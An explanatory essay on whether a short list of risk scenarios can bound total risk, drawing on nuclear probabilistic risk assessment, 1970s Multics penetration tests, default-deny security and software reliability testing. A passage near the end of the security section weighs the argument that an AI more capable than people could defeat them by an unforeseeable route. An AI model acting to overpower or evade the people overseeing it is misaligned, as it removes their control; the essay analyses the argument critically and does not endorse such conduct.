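# Listing threat scenarios versus assessing total risk: what a short list of pathways can and cannot show

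## What a list of risk scenarios can and cannot prove

Risk analysis means working out what could go wrong with an activity, how likely that is, and how much harm would follow. Engineers do it for nuclear reactors and aircraft, security specialists for computer networks, and a growing number of researchers for AI systems. Most of them identify pathways, each a sequence of events that leads from a hazard or an attacker to the harm. They describe each pathway concretely enough to judge how likely it is, and a pathway described in that much detail is called a scenario.

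People who examine several routes to a disaster and find each one very unlikely often conclude that the risk is small. This inference appears, for example, in the debate over a 2025 report on AI and human extinction by RAND, an American research organisation. The conclusion follows only if the routes nobody examined add little risk, and examining the listed routes does not establish that. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that the risk is large because the list is incomplete, when incompleteness does not show how much risk is missing. Avoiding both mistakes requires a definition of risk that explicitly includes the unexamined routes.

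### Risk as a set of triplets

Many analysts still use the definition of risk that Kaplan and Garrick (1981) gave in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers form a triplet, ⟨s, p, x⟩, where s describes the scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. For a factory, one triplet might be a fire or explosion, with a probability of 0.01%, $100,000 of damage and two injuries. The risk is the whole set of such triplets. Kaplan and Garrick chose not to reduce the set to probability times consequence, because that product can be the same for a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance.

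The set of scenarios also has to be complete. In a later lecture, *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) added a small "c" to the formula to mark this. He explained that analysts want all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones." This concession is sensible, but an analyst cannot know that a missing scenario is unimportant without knowing something about it.

### Fault trees, event trees and what they leave to judgment

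Engineers fill in the triplets systematically using probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list accident sequences, give each a probability and combine them into an overall figure. The landmark example is the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published to estimate the risk from nuclear power plants. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of two kinds of diagram, the fault tree and the event tree, to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

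A fault tree works backward from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. It connects events through OR-gates, where any one of the events below is enough, and AND-gates, where all of them have to occur. The standard manual, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), gives the example of a plant that loses all its on-site direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail, which is an AND-gate with three inputs.

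An event tree works forward from an initiating event, such as a broken coolant pipe. It branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works or fails, until every path ends in a safe shutdown or some degree of damage. Multiplying the probabilities along a path, each conditional on the events before it, gives the probability of that accident sequence.

The calculated risk can depend heavily on which events the tree includes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two generators fails on demand one time in 100 and the battery one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power one time in 10 million. Now suppose that a flood disables all three at once one time in 10,000. The true figure is then about a thousand times the calculated one because the tree had no branch for the flood, even though every number in it was correct.

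Vesely and colleagues warn that a fault tree does not model all possible causes of failure, and that the faults in it "cover only the most credible faults as assessed by the analyst." Kaplan thought that finding scenarios was partly a science but largely an art. He recommended replacing the question of what could go wrong with one from a Russian school of invention theory: "If I wanted to make something go wrong, how could I do it?" This helps people find more scenarios, but gives them no way to know when they have found them all.

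### The listed routes and the remainder

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, as Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase them, argued that the true list of scenarios is infinite while any analysis is finite, so they would not trust the result however careful the work. They worried about the scenarios "you haven't thought of." Kaplan and Garrick conceded that this was a valid point about risk analysis and proposed adding one more category, number N+1, to the N scenarios on the list to cover everything else. This makes the list logically complete, and the analyst then has to decide what probability to assign to category N+1. TU Delft's online textbook *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still teaches this method, on the ground that there are infinitely many possible scenarios and no analyst can consider them all.

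The bookkeeping is short. Take one defined harm, such as the melting of a reactor core in a given year. If it happens, it happens either by at least one listed route or only by routes that the analysis did not list. These two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

total risk = P(harm by at least one listed route) + remainder

The remainder is the probability that the harm comes about only by unlisted routes.

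The listed routes may overlap, since two of them could occur in the same year. If they never overlap, the first term is the sum of their probabilities. If they overlap as much as they can, so that the less likely routes occur only when the likeliest one does, the first term shrinks to the largest single probability. In every other case it lies somewhere between:

largest single-route probability ≤ P(harm by at least one listed route) ≤ sum of the route probabilities

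This gives a lower and an upper bound on the total risk. The total is at least the probability of the most likely listed route, because the remainder cannot be negative. It is at most the sum of the listed probabilities plus the largest possible remainder. Only the upper bound requires any knowledge of the unlisted routes.

In this example, which again uses invented figures, an analyst has examined three routes, estimated the risk of each at 0.1%, and wants to know whether the total risk is within a limit of 1%. The first row of the table shows this case, with a remainder anywhere from 0 to 5%. The other rows change one thing at a time.

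| Listed routes | Remainder | Total risk | Is the 1% limit met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.1% each | 0 to 5% | 0.1% to 5.3% | Unknown |
| Three at 0.01% each | 0 to 5% | 0.01% to 5.03% | Unknown |
| Three at 0.1% each | 0 to 0.5% | 0.1% to 0.8% | Yes |
| One at 2%, two at 0.1% | 0 to 5% | 2% to 7.2% | No |

In the second row, the listed routes are ten times less likely than in the first, perhaps after years of engineering work, but the upper bound has only fallen from 5.3% to 5.03%. More work on the same three routes will never show whether the total risk is within the limit. That requires evidence about the remainder. In the first row, evidence that the remainder is 0.7% or less would bring the total within the limit. In the last row, the analyst can ignore the remainder because a single route at 2% already exceeds the limit.

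This reasoning assumes that the route probabilities are correct, which they may not be. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis examined the Reactor Safety Study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and found errors in both directions (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The study's team gave no credit for the way operators improvise during an accident, which made the risk look larger, and dealt inadequately with single causes that disable several systems at once, which may have made it look smaller. The group could not tell whether the overall figure for a core melt was too high or too low, but it concluded that the stated margins of error were too narrow. Overestimates are a particular problem for the lower bound. Analysts often round a probability up to be on the safe side, and the true risk could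 be lower than the rounded figure, which therefore can't serve as a lower bound.

### Why one route proves more than many failures

Behind the arithmetic lies a plain point of logic. One working route proves that a route exists. "No route exists" is a claim about every route, including those that nobody has described, and no number of failed routes adds up to it. (The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same remark about testing programs for bugs.)

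An analyst can still rule out a harm in two cases. The first is when the routes to it are few and known. An inspector who has checked every plate and seam of a hull can say that it has no leak. The second is when the harm has a necessary condition, something that must hold on every route, listed or not, and that condition is absent. Fire needs oxygen, so if a sealed chamber contains none, nobody has to list the possible sources of a spark.

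When neither method is available, a search that finds nothing is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a route that exists. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% chance that some serious unlisted route exists, then searches and finds none. If the search had a 90% chance of finding such a route if one existed, the probability that one exists falls to about 9% by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. If the search had only a 20% chance of finding it, the probability falls to about 44%. The two searches could produce identical reports, with the same routes and the same low probabilities. A reader who wants to know how much weight to give "we found nothing else" therefore needs to ask how the analysts searched and how often that kind of search finds what is there.

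The existence of unlisted routes does not show that the total risk is large. In the first row of the table, the risk could be 5.3%, but it could equally be 0.1%. Unlisted routes give us a reason to distrust the upper bound, but no reason to raise the lower one. Kaplan and Garrick made a similar point in their second answer to a critic who wanted to conclude that nobody should build reactors. They replied that whatever a country does instead also needs a risk analysis, which will be incomplete too, so incompleteness alone cannot favour one option over another. This seems right, but it does not show that the risk from unlisted routes is the same for every option. People have had more chances to discover the routes for a technology with a century of accidents behind it than for one that is five years old, so a comparison that leaves out the unlisted routes for both favours the newer one.

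### Where the two sides part

Critics argue that low risk estimates for the listed pathways do not set an upper limit on the total risk. Claiming that the total is small therefore requires a separate argument that the risk from unlisted pathways is also small.

Opponents of this view argue that a claim of risk with no specific mechanism cannot be tested or acted on, and could be made against any activity. They conclude that analysts should base their estimates on pathways they can describe, and add new ones as people propose them.

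Both sides can accept the accounting above, but they disagree about how much risk a list usually leaves out and whether anyone can put a limit on that omitted risk. The inference is a fair rule of thumb, despite the gap in its logic, if good analysts seldom miss more than a small fraction of the risk, but it is dangerous if they often miss most of it. Kaplan and Garrick thought such a limit was possible. They pointed out that analysts always have at least the evidence that no scenario in the "other" category has happened yet, since analysts would have moved it onto the list if it had. They proposed to weigh that evidence with Bayes' theorem like any other.

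Lewis and colleagues faced both questions over the Reactor Safety Study, and the seven members disagreed on the answers. They agreed that mathematical completeness is impossible and that one should ask instead for "reasonable assurance that only small contributions are omitted." They considered an omission significant if it would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more. They also distinguished routes the team knew of but dropped as too improbable from routes it never thought of. A rough sum over the dropped routes shows whether they matter together, but the team can't include routes it never thought of in such a sum.

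For unlisted accident sequences, the group looked to experience. In the three years since the study came out, nobody had found a new sequence that would double or triple the estimated risk. Reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years, long enough that early signs of an unlisted type of accident might have begun to appear, and the only candidate was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Some members concluded that unlisted sequences could multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had, in the report's words, a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the total probability of known and unknown sequences was well below the limit set by experience. The operating record covers both listed and unlisted sequences, but a few hundred reactor-years without a core melt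 cannot by themselves show that the yearly chance of one per reactor is as low as one in many thousands.

Analysts of AI have less information to work with. Probabilistic risk assessment assumes that engineers can broadly identify in advance how a system might fail, and Jackson and colleagues argue that this assumption fits poorly with general-purpose AI systems working in open-ended settings. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, build on Kaplan and Garrick's work. They accept that not all scenarios "can or need to be modeled" and select representative ones by combining types of attacker, target and method of attack. They add that the models must cover a large enough part of the possible risks for anyone to rely on them when deciding whether to release a system. They also report that data on harm directly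 linked to AI are scarce, so there is still little experience against which to check how much of the risk the chosen scenarios cover.

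## The case from security engineering: attackers choose the route

The calculations so far have treated each route as a matter of chance, such as whether a pipe breaks. But burglars, spies and hackers try one route after another until one works. Security engineers call such attackers adversaries. Since the early 1970s, these engineers have argued that a short list of examined routes is far less useful against adversaries than against accidents.

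### How an adversary changes the arithmetic

Suppose a system has ten equally likely routes to failure, and an engineer closes nine of them. If failures happen by accident, this removes 90% of the risk, because closing those routes doesn't make failure by the tenth more likely. But an attacker who finds a route closed can look for another, and one who finds the tenth route with probability 0.8 still succeeds 80% of the time.

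The benefit of closing routes depends on how well the attacker searches. Let q be the chance that the attacker finds any given open route, independently of the others. With n routes open, the attacker misses all of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and so succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table compares accidents, a skilled attacker and a weak attacker.

| Routes left open | Accident risk, as a share of the original | Success rate, skilled attacker (q = 0.8) | Success rate, weak attacker (q = 0.05) |
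|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | over 99.99% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 99.97% | 23% |
| 2 | 20% | 96% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Against the skilled attacker, the first eight closures lower the success rate by four percentage points in total, while the tenth lowers it by 80. Most of the benefit comes from closing the last route, and an engineer with an incomplete list cannot know which route that is. Against the weak attacker, the figures resemble those for accidents, and closing nine routes cuts the success rate by about seven eighths. Much of the disagreement over short lists is about which of these two columns describes the attackers people face.

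Closing a listed route can also increase the remainder, because the attacker who would have used it moves to another, perhaps an unlisted one. Because of this substitution, a route's probability depends on which other routes are open. An analyst may correctly put a difficult route at 0.1% because an easier one exists, but that estimate is out of date once somebody closes the easier one. Roger Schell, a US Air Force officer who spent the 1970s breaking into military computers with permission, wrote in *Computer Security* (1979) that a single number for the probability of a threat can be based on the assumption of a random incident when the real danger is a planned penetration.

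### Movie-plot threats

The security writer Bruce Schneier made substitution familiar outside computing with the phrase "movie-plot threat", meaning an attack scenario as specific as an action film's plot. After the London bombings of July 2005, American officials began searching subway passengers. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, Schneier (2005) argued that if a country spends billions defending its subways and terrorists bomb a bus instead, it has wasted the money. He granted that the searches make commuting safer, but argued that they also push attacks toward less defended targets, so the country as a whole is no safer. He thought officials paid for such defences anyway because the public would judge them in hindsight and not accept "we didn't know the target" as an excuse.

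Schneier (2011) accepted that film-like plots do happen, remarking in *Terrorism in the U.S. Since 9/11* that some of the American terrorism cases on a list he reviewed would make pretty good films. He objected to defending against particular plots because there are too many possible ones and terrorists can change tactics or targets too easily. He wanted the money to go to intelligence and investigation, which can stop terrorists and cut off their funds whatever they are planning, and to emergency response, which limits the damage from any attack. Investigators in effect go after necessary conditions, since every plot needs somebody to carry it out.

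The claim that the country ends up no safer holds only if the attacker's next target is nearly as good as the first. Schneier himself noted that aeroplanes are unusually attractive targets because a small bomb can kill everyone aboard. Diverting an attacker from an aeroplane to a bus stop may save a hundred lives even if it prevents no attack. Guarding a listed target is less valuable when attackers can switch to another, and working out how much less requires an estimate of the harm they could do elsewhere.

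### Penetrate and patch

The best early evidence about skilled attackers comes from the US Air Force, which wanted to let people with different security clearances share one computer. It asked a panel of specialists to plan the research needed to make this safe. Existing computers could not keep secrets from users who lacked the clearance to see them. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), attributed this to the designers' assumption that the environment was benign and any violation would be an accident. They had therefore built controls to contain errors.

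The usual test of such a machine was to hire a "tiger team" to break in. Anderson doubted the value of this because the result depends on who is on the team, and repairing the flaws it finds gives no assurance that it found them all. No tiger team was known to have failed, but if one did, the most anyone could say was that the security of the system was "unknown."

"Unknown" is a little too strict, because a failed attack by a team that nearly always succeeds is Bayesian evidence that few holes remain. That evidence is weak if different teams find different holes, and Schell reported that new attackers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could.

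He had seen this on Multics, an operating system with a reputation as the most secure of its day. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) describes how they attacked it for the Air Force. They later reprinted the report with a commentary, *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002). Working part-time, they aimed only to find one weakness each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They found these and two more software flaws. By their conservative estimate, finding and confirming the weaknesses and writing convenient tools for using them took 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. These totals exclude the program they wrote to test the hardware and the time spent breaking the password cipher. The break-ins required the skill of a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of programming Multics.

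Karger and Schell's hardware test shows that a machine can have a low risk of accidental failure and still be easy to attack. They wrote a program that checked once a minute whether any part of the security hardware had failed. It ran for 1,100 hours over a year and detected no random failures. During the same tests, they noticed that a particular arrangement of instructions made the processor skip its check on whether a user had permission to read or alter data. Engineers had introduced the fault while modifying machines already in use. An analyst estimating risk from component failures would have rated the hardware highly and missed a flaw that let any attacker who knew the arrangement bypass the check at will.

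An adversary can also add routes, which a list drawn up beforehand could not have included. Karger and Schell planted "trap doors", hidden instructions that let their author past the controls. One opened only to a 72-bit password, so a tester entering random values would have had about one chance in 4.7 × 10²¹ of triggering it on each try. They placed another, in a harmless form, in the manufacturer Honeywell's own copy of the software, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. The published report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year later, when auditors at a General Motors site noticed an odd error message.

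Honeywell corrected the reported flaws in its next Multics machine. The tiger team broke into that one too, through a flaw that the corrections had introduced. Schell called this cycle the "penetrate and patch treadmill". The designer has to find and repair every hole, because an attacker needs only one. Schell expected the greater danger to come later, when systems had improved enough that tiger teams could no longer break in and people took their failure as proof of safety.

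Attackers can also hide their break-ins, so a defender who has seen no breach may have missed one. Kaplan and Garrick argue that analysts always have some evidence about unlisted scenarios, namely that none has happened yet. That argument works for reactor accidents because people notice them, but spies try to leave no trace. The Germans trusted their Enigma cipher machine throughout the Second World War while the British read the messages, and the Multics team deleted the records of its own break-in from the system's log.

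All this evidence comes from people with a case to make. Schell was protesting against the cancellation of an Air Force programme to build more secure computers, and he drew only on tests in which he had taken part, so his successes are not a fair sample. Anderson's remark covers every known tiger team but, like Schell's evidence, is limited to the machines of one period. It supports a prediction about similar machines, but is weaker evidence about machines since built to withstand attack.

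### Default deny and the security mindset

Marcus Ranum, who designed some of the first firewalls, describes the same failure in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). A system with what he calls "default permit" allows everything that nobody has forbidden. Early network managers blocked three or so services they knew were dangerous and let everything else through. To keep such a system safe, someone has to maintain a list of every known danger, which Ranum calls "enumerating badness". An antivirus package of the time listed more than 75,000 viruses, and the list kept growing, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer.

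He therefore proposed listing the 30 and refusing to run anything else, an approach called "default deny". It stops even a virus nobody has imagined, because the virus is not on the list of permitted programs. If the owner leaves a needed program off that list, somebody complains the same morning, whereas if an antivirus company leaves a virus off its list, the customer may learn of it only after the damage.

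Ranum also applied the idea to monitoring computers. The first version of one of his products searched system logs for entries that matched a list of suspicious ones. The second version discarded the entries he knew to be uninteresting and showed him the rest, which revealed conditions he would never have thought to look for. This let him examine part of the remainder directly. Few risk analysts can do the same, because the method needs a complete record of events in which most of the normal ones are recognisable.

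Default deny leaves some routes open. An approved browser can contain a flaw that lets an attacker in. Large organisations may also struggle to list everything they need to permit. Ranum had little patience with managers who said this. The security writer Daniel Miessler liked the idea of listing what to permit, but still titled his reply *Markus Ranum an Idealist to a Fault*.

Anderson's panel had already proposed narrowing the problem with a "reference monitor", a single checkpoint that compares every request for data with a list of what each user may do. The checkpoint has to resist tampering, no request may bypass it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. The panel observed that one Honeywell operating system, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too large. Every attack on the data has to get past a working monitor, which gives the defender a necessary condition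 to check. Whether mathematical proof can show that a real monitor works is a separate question, and software checks also depend on the hardware, as the processor fault in Multics showed.

Schneier calls this way of thinking the "security mindset". Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* quotes a passage in which he wrote that engineers ordinarily think about how to make a thing work, whereas the security mindset means thinking about how to make it fail. *Security Mindset*, a page on the forum LessWrong, reproduces one of his examples, a liquid that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's first thought was to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police.

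Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks this talent for spotting attacks is the easier half of the mindset. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he calls it "ordinary paranoia" and warns that people who have it can overestimate their safety. They imagine an attack, block it, and then imagine another. The harder half is to look for a short argument, with as few assumptions as possible, that the whole system is secure, so that safety does not depend on having imagined the right attacks.

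An ordinary paranoid guards a password file against every thief they can think of. A designer with the deeper habit stores the passwords only in scrambled form, so that the file should be useless to a thief however they obtain it. Multics did this, but attackers obtained the scrambled file from a large university's machine and broke the cipher. The design had replaced many assumptions about thieves with the single assumption that the cipher was secure, which was wrong. Relying on that one assumption is still an improvement, because specialists can study one cipher far more thoroughly than they can imagine thieves.

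### Predicting the loss without the moves

Critics of short lists are often asked to name the route they are worried about. Yudkowsky and others answer with an analogy to chess. An amateur playing a world champion can be almost certain of losing but cannot say which moves will do it, because an amateur who could predict the champion's moves would play as well as the champion. On this view, the demand for an exact route is mistaken, since being unable to foresee it is part of facing a stronger opponent.

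The argument is sound for chess, and it is worth asking what makes it so. The players share fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, and there is a long record of results. The Elo rating system turns that record into predictions. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points gives about a 91% chance of winning, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. The formula does not include any moves. Confidence in these figures comes from thousands of earlier games in which players with such leads won about that often.

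Skill alone is also not enough. With only the two kings left on the board, the champion cannot beat a beginner, because there is no way to win. If the beginner starts with an extra queen and two rooks, the ratings no longer apply, since they come from games between equal armies. So anyone who applies the argument to another contest needs to say what takes the place of the ratings, and give some reason to think that the stronger side has a way to win from its current position.

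By the 1970s, tiger teams had attacked many computer systems and had always got in, so an observer could sensibly bet that the next team would succeed without knowing which hole it would use. There is no comparable record for the claim that an AI system more capable than people would defeat them, because that contest has never taken place. Results from narrower contests, such as hacking exercises, might serve as a partial substitute, but anyone relying on them has to argue that they carry over to a contest with different stakes and resources. Without some such record, the chess argument shows only that someone can predict defeat without naming the route. It doesn't show how likely defeat is, and the prediction is open to the criticism that no observation could prove it wrong. The security researcher Cormac Herley has made the same criticism of claims in his own field.

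### What lists of observed attacks can do

The main objection to this argument is that few attackers search thoroughly for the best route. They have budgets and deadlines, attack many targets at once, and mostly reuse methods that have worked before. Defenders can therefore learn from past attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that investigators have seen attackers use. Government agencies and companies keep similar catalogues of software flaws that attackers have exploited.

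The figures support the objection. CVE, the public register of known flaws, gained more than 48,000 entries in 2025, and attackers exploited barely 1% of that year's disclosures, according to the *2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* from VulnCheck (2026), which sells such data. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of CVE entries, against 1.9% a year earlier. These percentages are higher than 1% partly because they include older flaws that attackers had only just begun to use. Finding more flaws has not so far led to a matching rise in attacks. Of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, attackers had exploited 14.

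Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports the opposite trend. It counts only severe flaws, and puts the exploited share at under 0.1% in 2022 and 0.8% in 2025. Both companies sell protection against these attacks, and they count different things over different periods. They agree that attackers use a very small share of the available flaws, so a defender with limited time does well to repair the flaws in the catalogue first. The weak-attacker column of the table applies to attackers who would sooner find an easier victim than search for a new route, and closing known routes removes most of the risk from them.

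The other 98 or 99% of flaws in these figures are not necessarily harmless. Attackers may ignore them because the few they use still work on enough machines. If every defender repaired those few, some attackers would give up and others would turn to flaws that nobody has yet seen exploited. The percentage therefore reflects what attackers choose under present defences, and it can change as they switch to other flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) also warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces well after a flaw becomes public, so the count lags, and attacks that nobody detects never enter it.

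A catalogue of observed attacks also cannot list a route until attackers have used it on someone. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the 884 flaws VulnCheck first saw exploited in 2025, attackers had used 28.96% on or before the day the CVE entry appeared, up from 23.6% in 2024. For those roughly 256 flaws, a defender who waited for the CVE entry could not have been sure of acting before attackers did. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that some of these flaws had already appeared in public notices, so the figure overstates how often attackers used a route that nobody else knew. However, among the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs used, people first learned of 56.4% because VulnCheck or others saw attackers exploiting them.

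How well such a list protects a defender therefore depends on whether the attacker would settle for an easier target and whether the defender can survive being the first victim of a new attack. An intelligence service that wants one particular computer will pay for a new route when the known ones are closed. If a system has no history of attacks, there is no list to borrow. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to his dialogue. He suggests that an ordinary paranoid might be able to secure a simple system by looking up the usual defences and using well-tested software, but that a very novel system calls for much more.

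A reader of the sequel who had worked in fraud prevention objected that large companies often prevent fraud rather badly and come to little harm. They lose a small fraction of their costs to fraud each year and decline to buy the elaborate defences their security experts want. If the experts were right, the reader added, the world's financial system would be about to collapse. The companies' choice is reasonable for fraud, because each loss is small and they can learn from it which route to close next, but the same choice would be reckless if the first loss were so large that nobody was left to learn from it.

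## What passing tests shows about software

Software testers have the same problem as analysts of reactors and computer networks, because a program can fail on inputs nobody thought to try. But rerunning a program takes almost no effort, so a tester can try millions of inputs, count the failures and calculate how strong the evidence from a clean record is. That evidence is stronger than the best-known saying about testing suggests, but only under a condition that many tests don't meet.

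Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A passed test proves only that the program handled that one input, and most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try. A program that reads a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second can try them all in a little over four seconds. Testing every input would take the same computer about 585 years if the program read two such numbers, and about 2.5 trillion years if it read three. A program that reads even a small photograph takes in as much data as thousands of these numbers.

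Dijkstra allowed for programs like the one that reads a single number. In the same essay, according to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, he discussed functions with so few inputs that someone can test them all. For larger programs, without a mathematical proof, a tester can show only that the program rarely fails, which is a weaker claim than that it has no bugs.

### How much a clean record proves

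Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in real use. A tester draws n inputs at random from that use, independently of one another, and the program passes every test. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one failure in 1,000. If the program failed more often than that, fewer than 5% of testers who ran 3,000 random tests would see no failures. This describes how the method performs. To say that the failure rate is below the bound with 95% probability, a tester would also need to say how likely the various rates seemed before the tests.

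Random inputs run into a fault as often as real users do, so testers don't have to list the faults first. The bound is an upper limit on the chance of failure from all faults together, including those nobody has imagined.

For a machine that runs continuously at a constant failure rate, hours of operation replace the number of tests. The table gives the failure-free hours needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the machine meets each of three targets.

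| Target: at most one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

### One failure in a billion hours

The last row is a real target. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that the usual requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, although the official figure excluded software faults. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one. One safety-critical processor for urban trains had to fail less than once per trillion hours.

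In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, described the same difficulty in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Ten copies would reduce the wait to 114,000 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten.

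They then examined two shortcuts. The first was to fit a curve to the failure rate as it falls while testers find and repair bugs, then extrapolate to later versions. They tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. But even if failure rates kept following the curves, testers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, to find the last bug that had to be removed.

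Littlewood and Strigini explain why reliability improves much more slowly as testing continues. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In tests of one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester with one machine will almost certainly never see such a fault, but it will appear about 200 times a year if a million machines run the program.

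The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote on their outputs. If each version fails on one run in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three runs in a trillion. The same reasoning is behind backup generators, and in both cases it is wrong if the failures aren't independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so different teams make mistakes in the same places. Voting still made programs more reliable in such experiments, but by much less than it would have if the failures were independent.

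Testing cannot show that versions of a program fail independently either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably still not show a joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent.

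A Bayesian calculation gives much the same result. Littlewood and Strigini start from an observer with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate. If the program has run for some period without failing, say a thousand hours, this observer should give it an even chance of running for the same period again without failing. Anyone who claims an even chance of surviving a million hours after testing for only a thousand must more or less have believed it before the tests began.

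The developers' record gives only limited support for a strong prior belief that new software will work. If a method of writing software has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and each project had the same unknown chance of success, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is about 92%, which is too low for software that an aircraft's safety depends on. The calculation also assumes that past projects resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

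Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the obstacle is a shortage of evidence, which better statistics cannot fix. Butler and Finelli see two alternatives and dislike both: ask for less reliability, or give up measuring it by experiment. The aviation guidelines of the time gave up measurement. They set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini consider far short of the assurance needed. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surrounding system so that it does not depend on nearly perfect software. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, for example, analysts were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, a tester can support that figure with 30,000 tests without a failure.

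This position has lasted. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* again describes the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest." *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the 2010 edition of the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

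These results apply less to systems that receive inputs rarely, because a tester can run through centuries of use in a short time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, reaching their target takes about 16 months of testing. They doubt that this helps much in practice, because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, slower systems usually need longer for each input, and somebody has to check every answer.

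The other limit is that software can be very reliable even when no one can prove it. American telephone switches ran complex programs and reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such products exist, but object that people learn how good a product is only after its users have tested it by running many copies for a long time.

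### Tests have to resemble real use

The 3/n bound depends on drawing the tests at random from actual use. If they come from somewhere else, the bound applies only to the failure rate on inputs like the tests.

Suppose a payroll program miscalculates pay for anyone who changes jobs mid-month, which is 1% of cases. Its testers write 10,000 cases by hand and never think of a job change. The program passes them all, so 3/n gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, when the real rate is more than 30 times as high. An analyst listing threat scenarios likewise leaves out the ones they don't think of, and anyone who tests an AI model only on prompts they thought of themselves runs the same risk.

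A program that passes many deliberately hard tests may still fail on an ordinary input. A bridge that has carried twice its normal load will carry the normal one, because the strain on it rises smoothly with the weight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such scale of stress. It fails on particular combinations of events, which an ordinary input may trigger. Reliability also varies with the user, so an operating system that seldom fails at one site may fail often at another.

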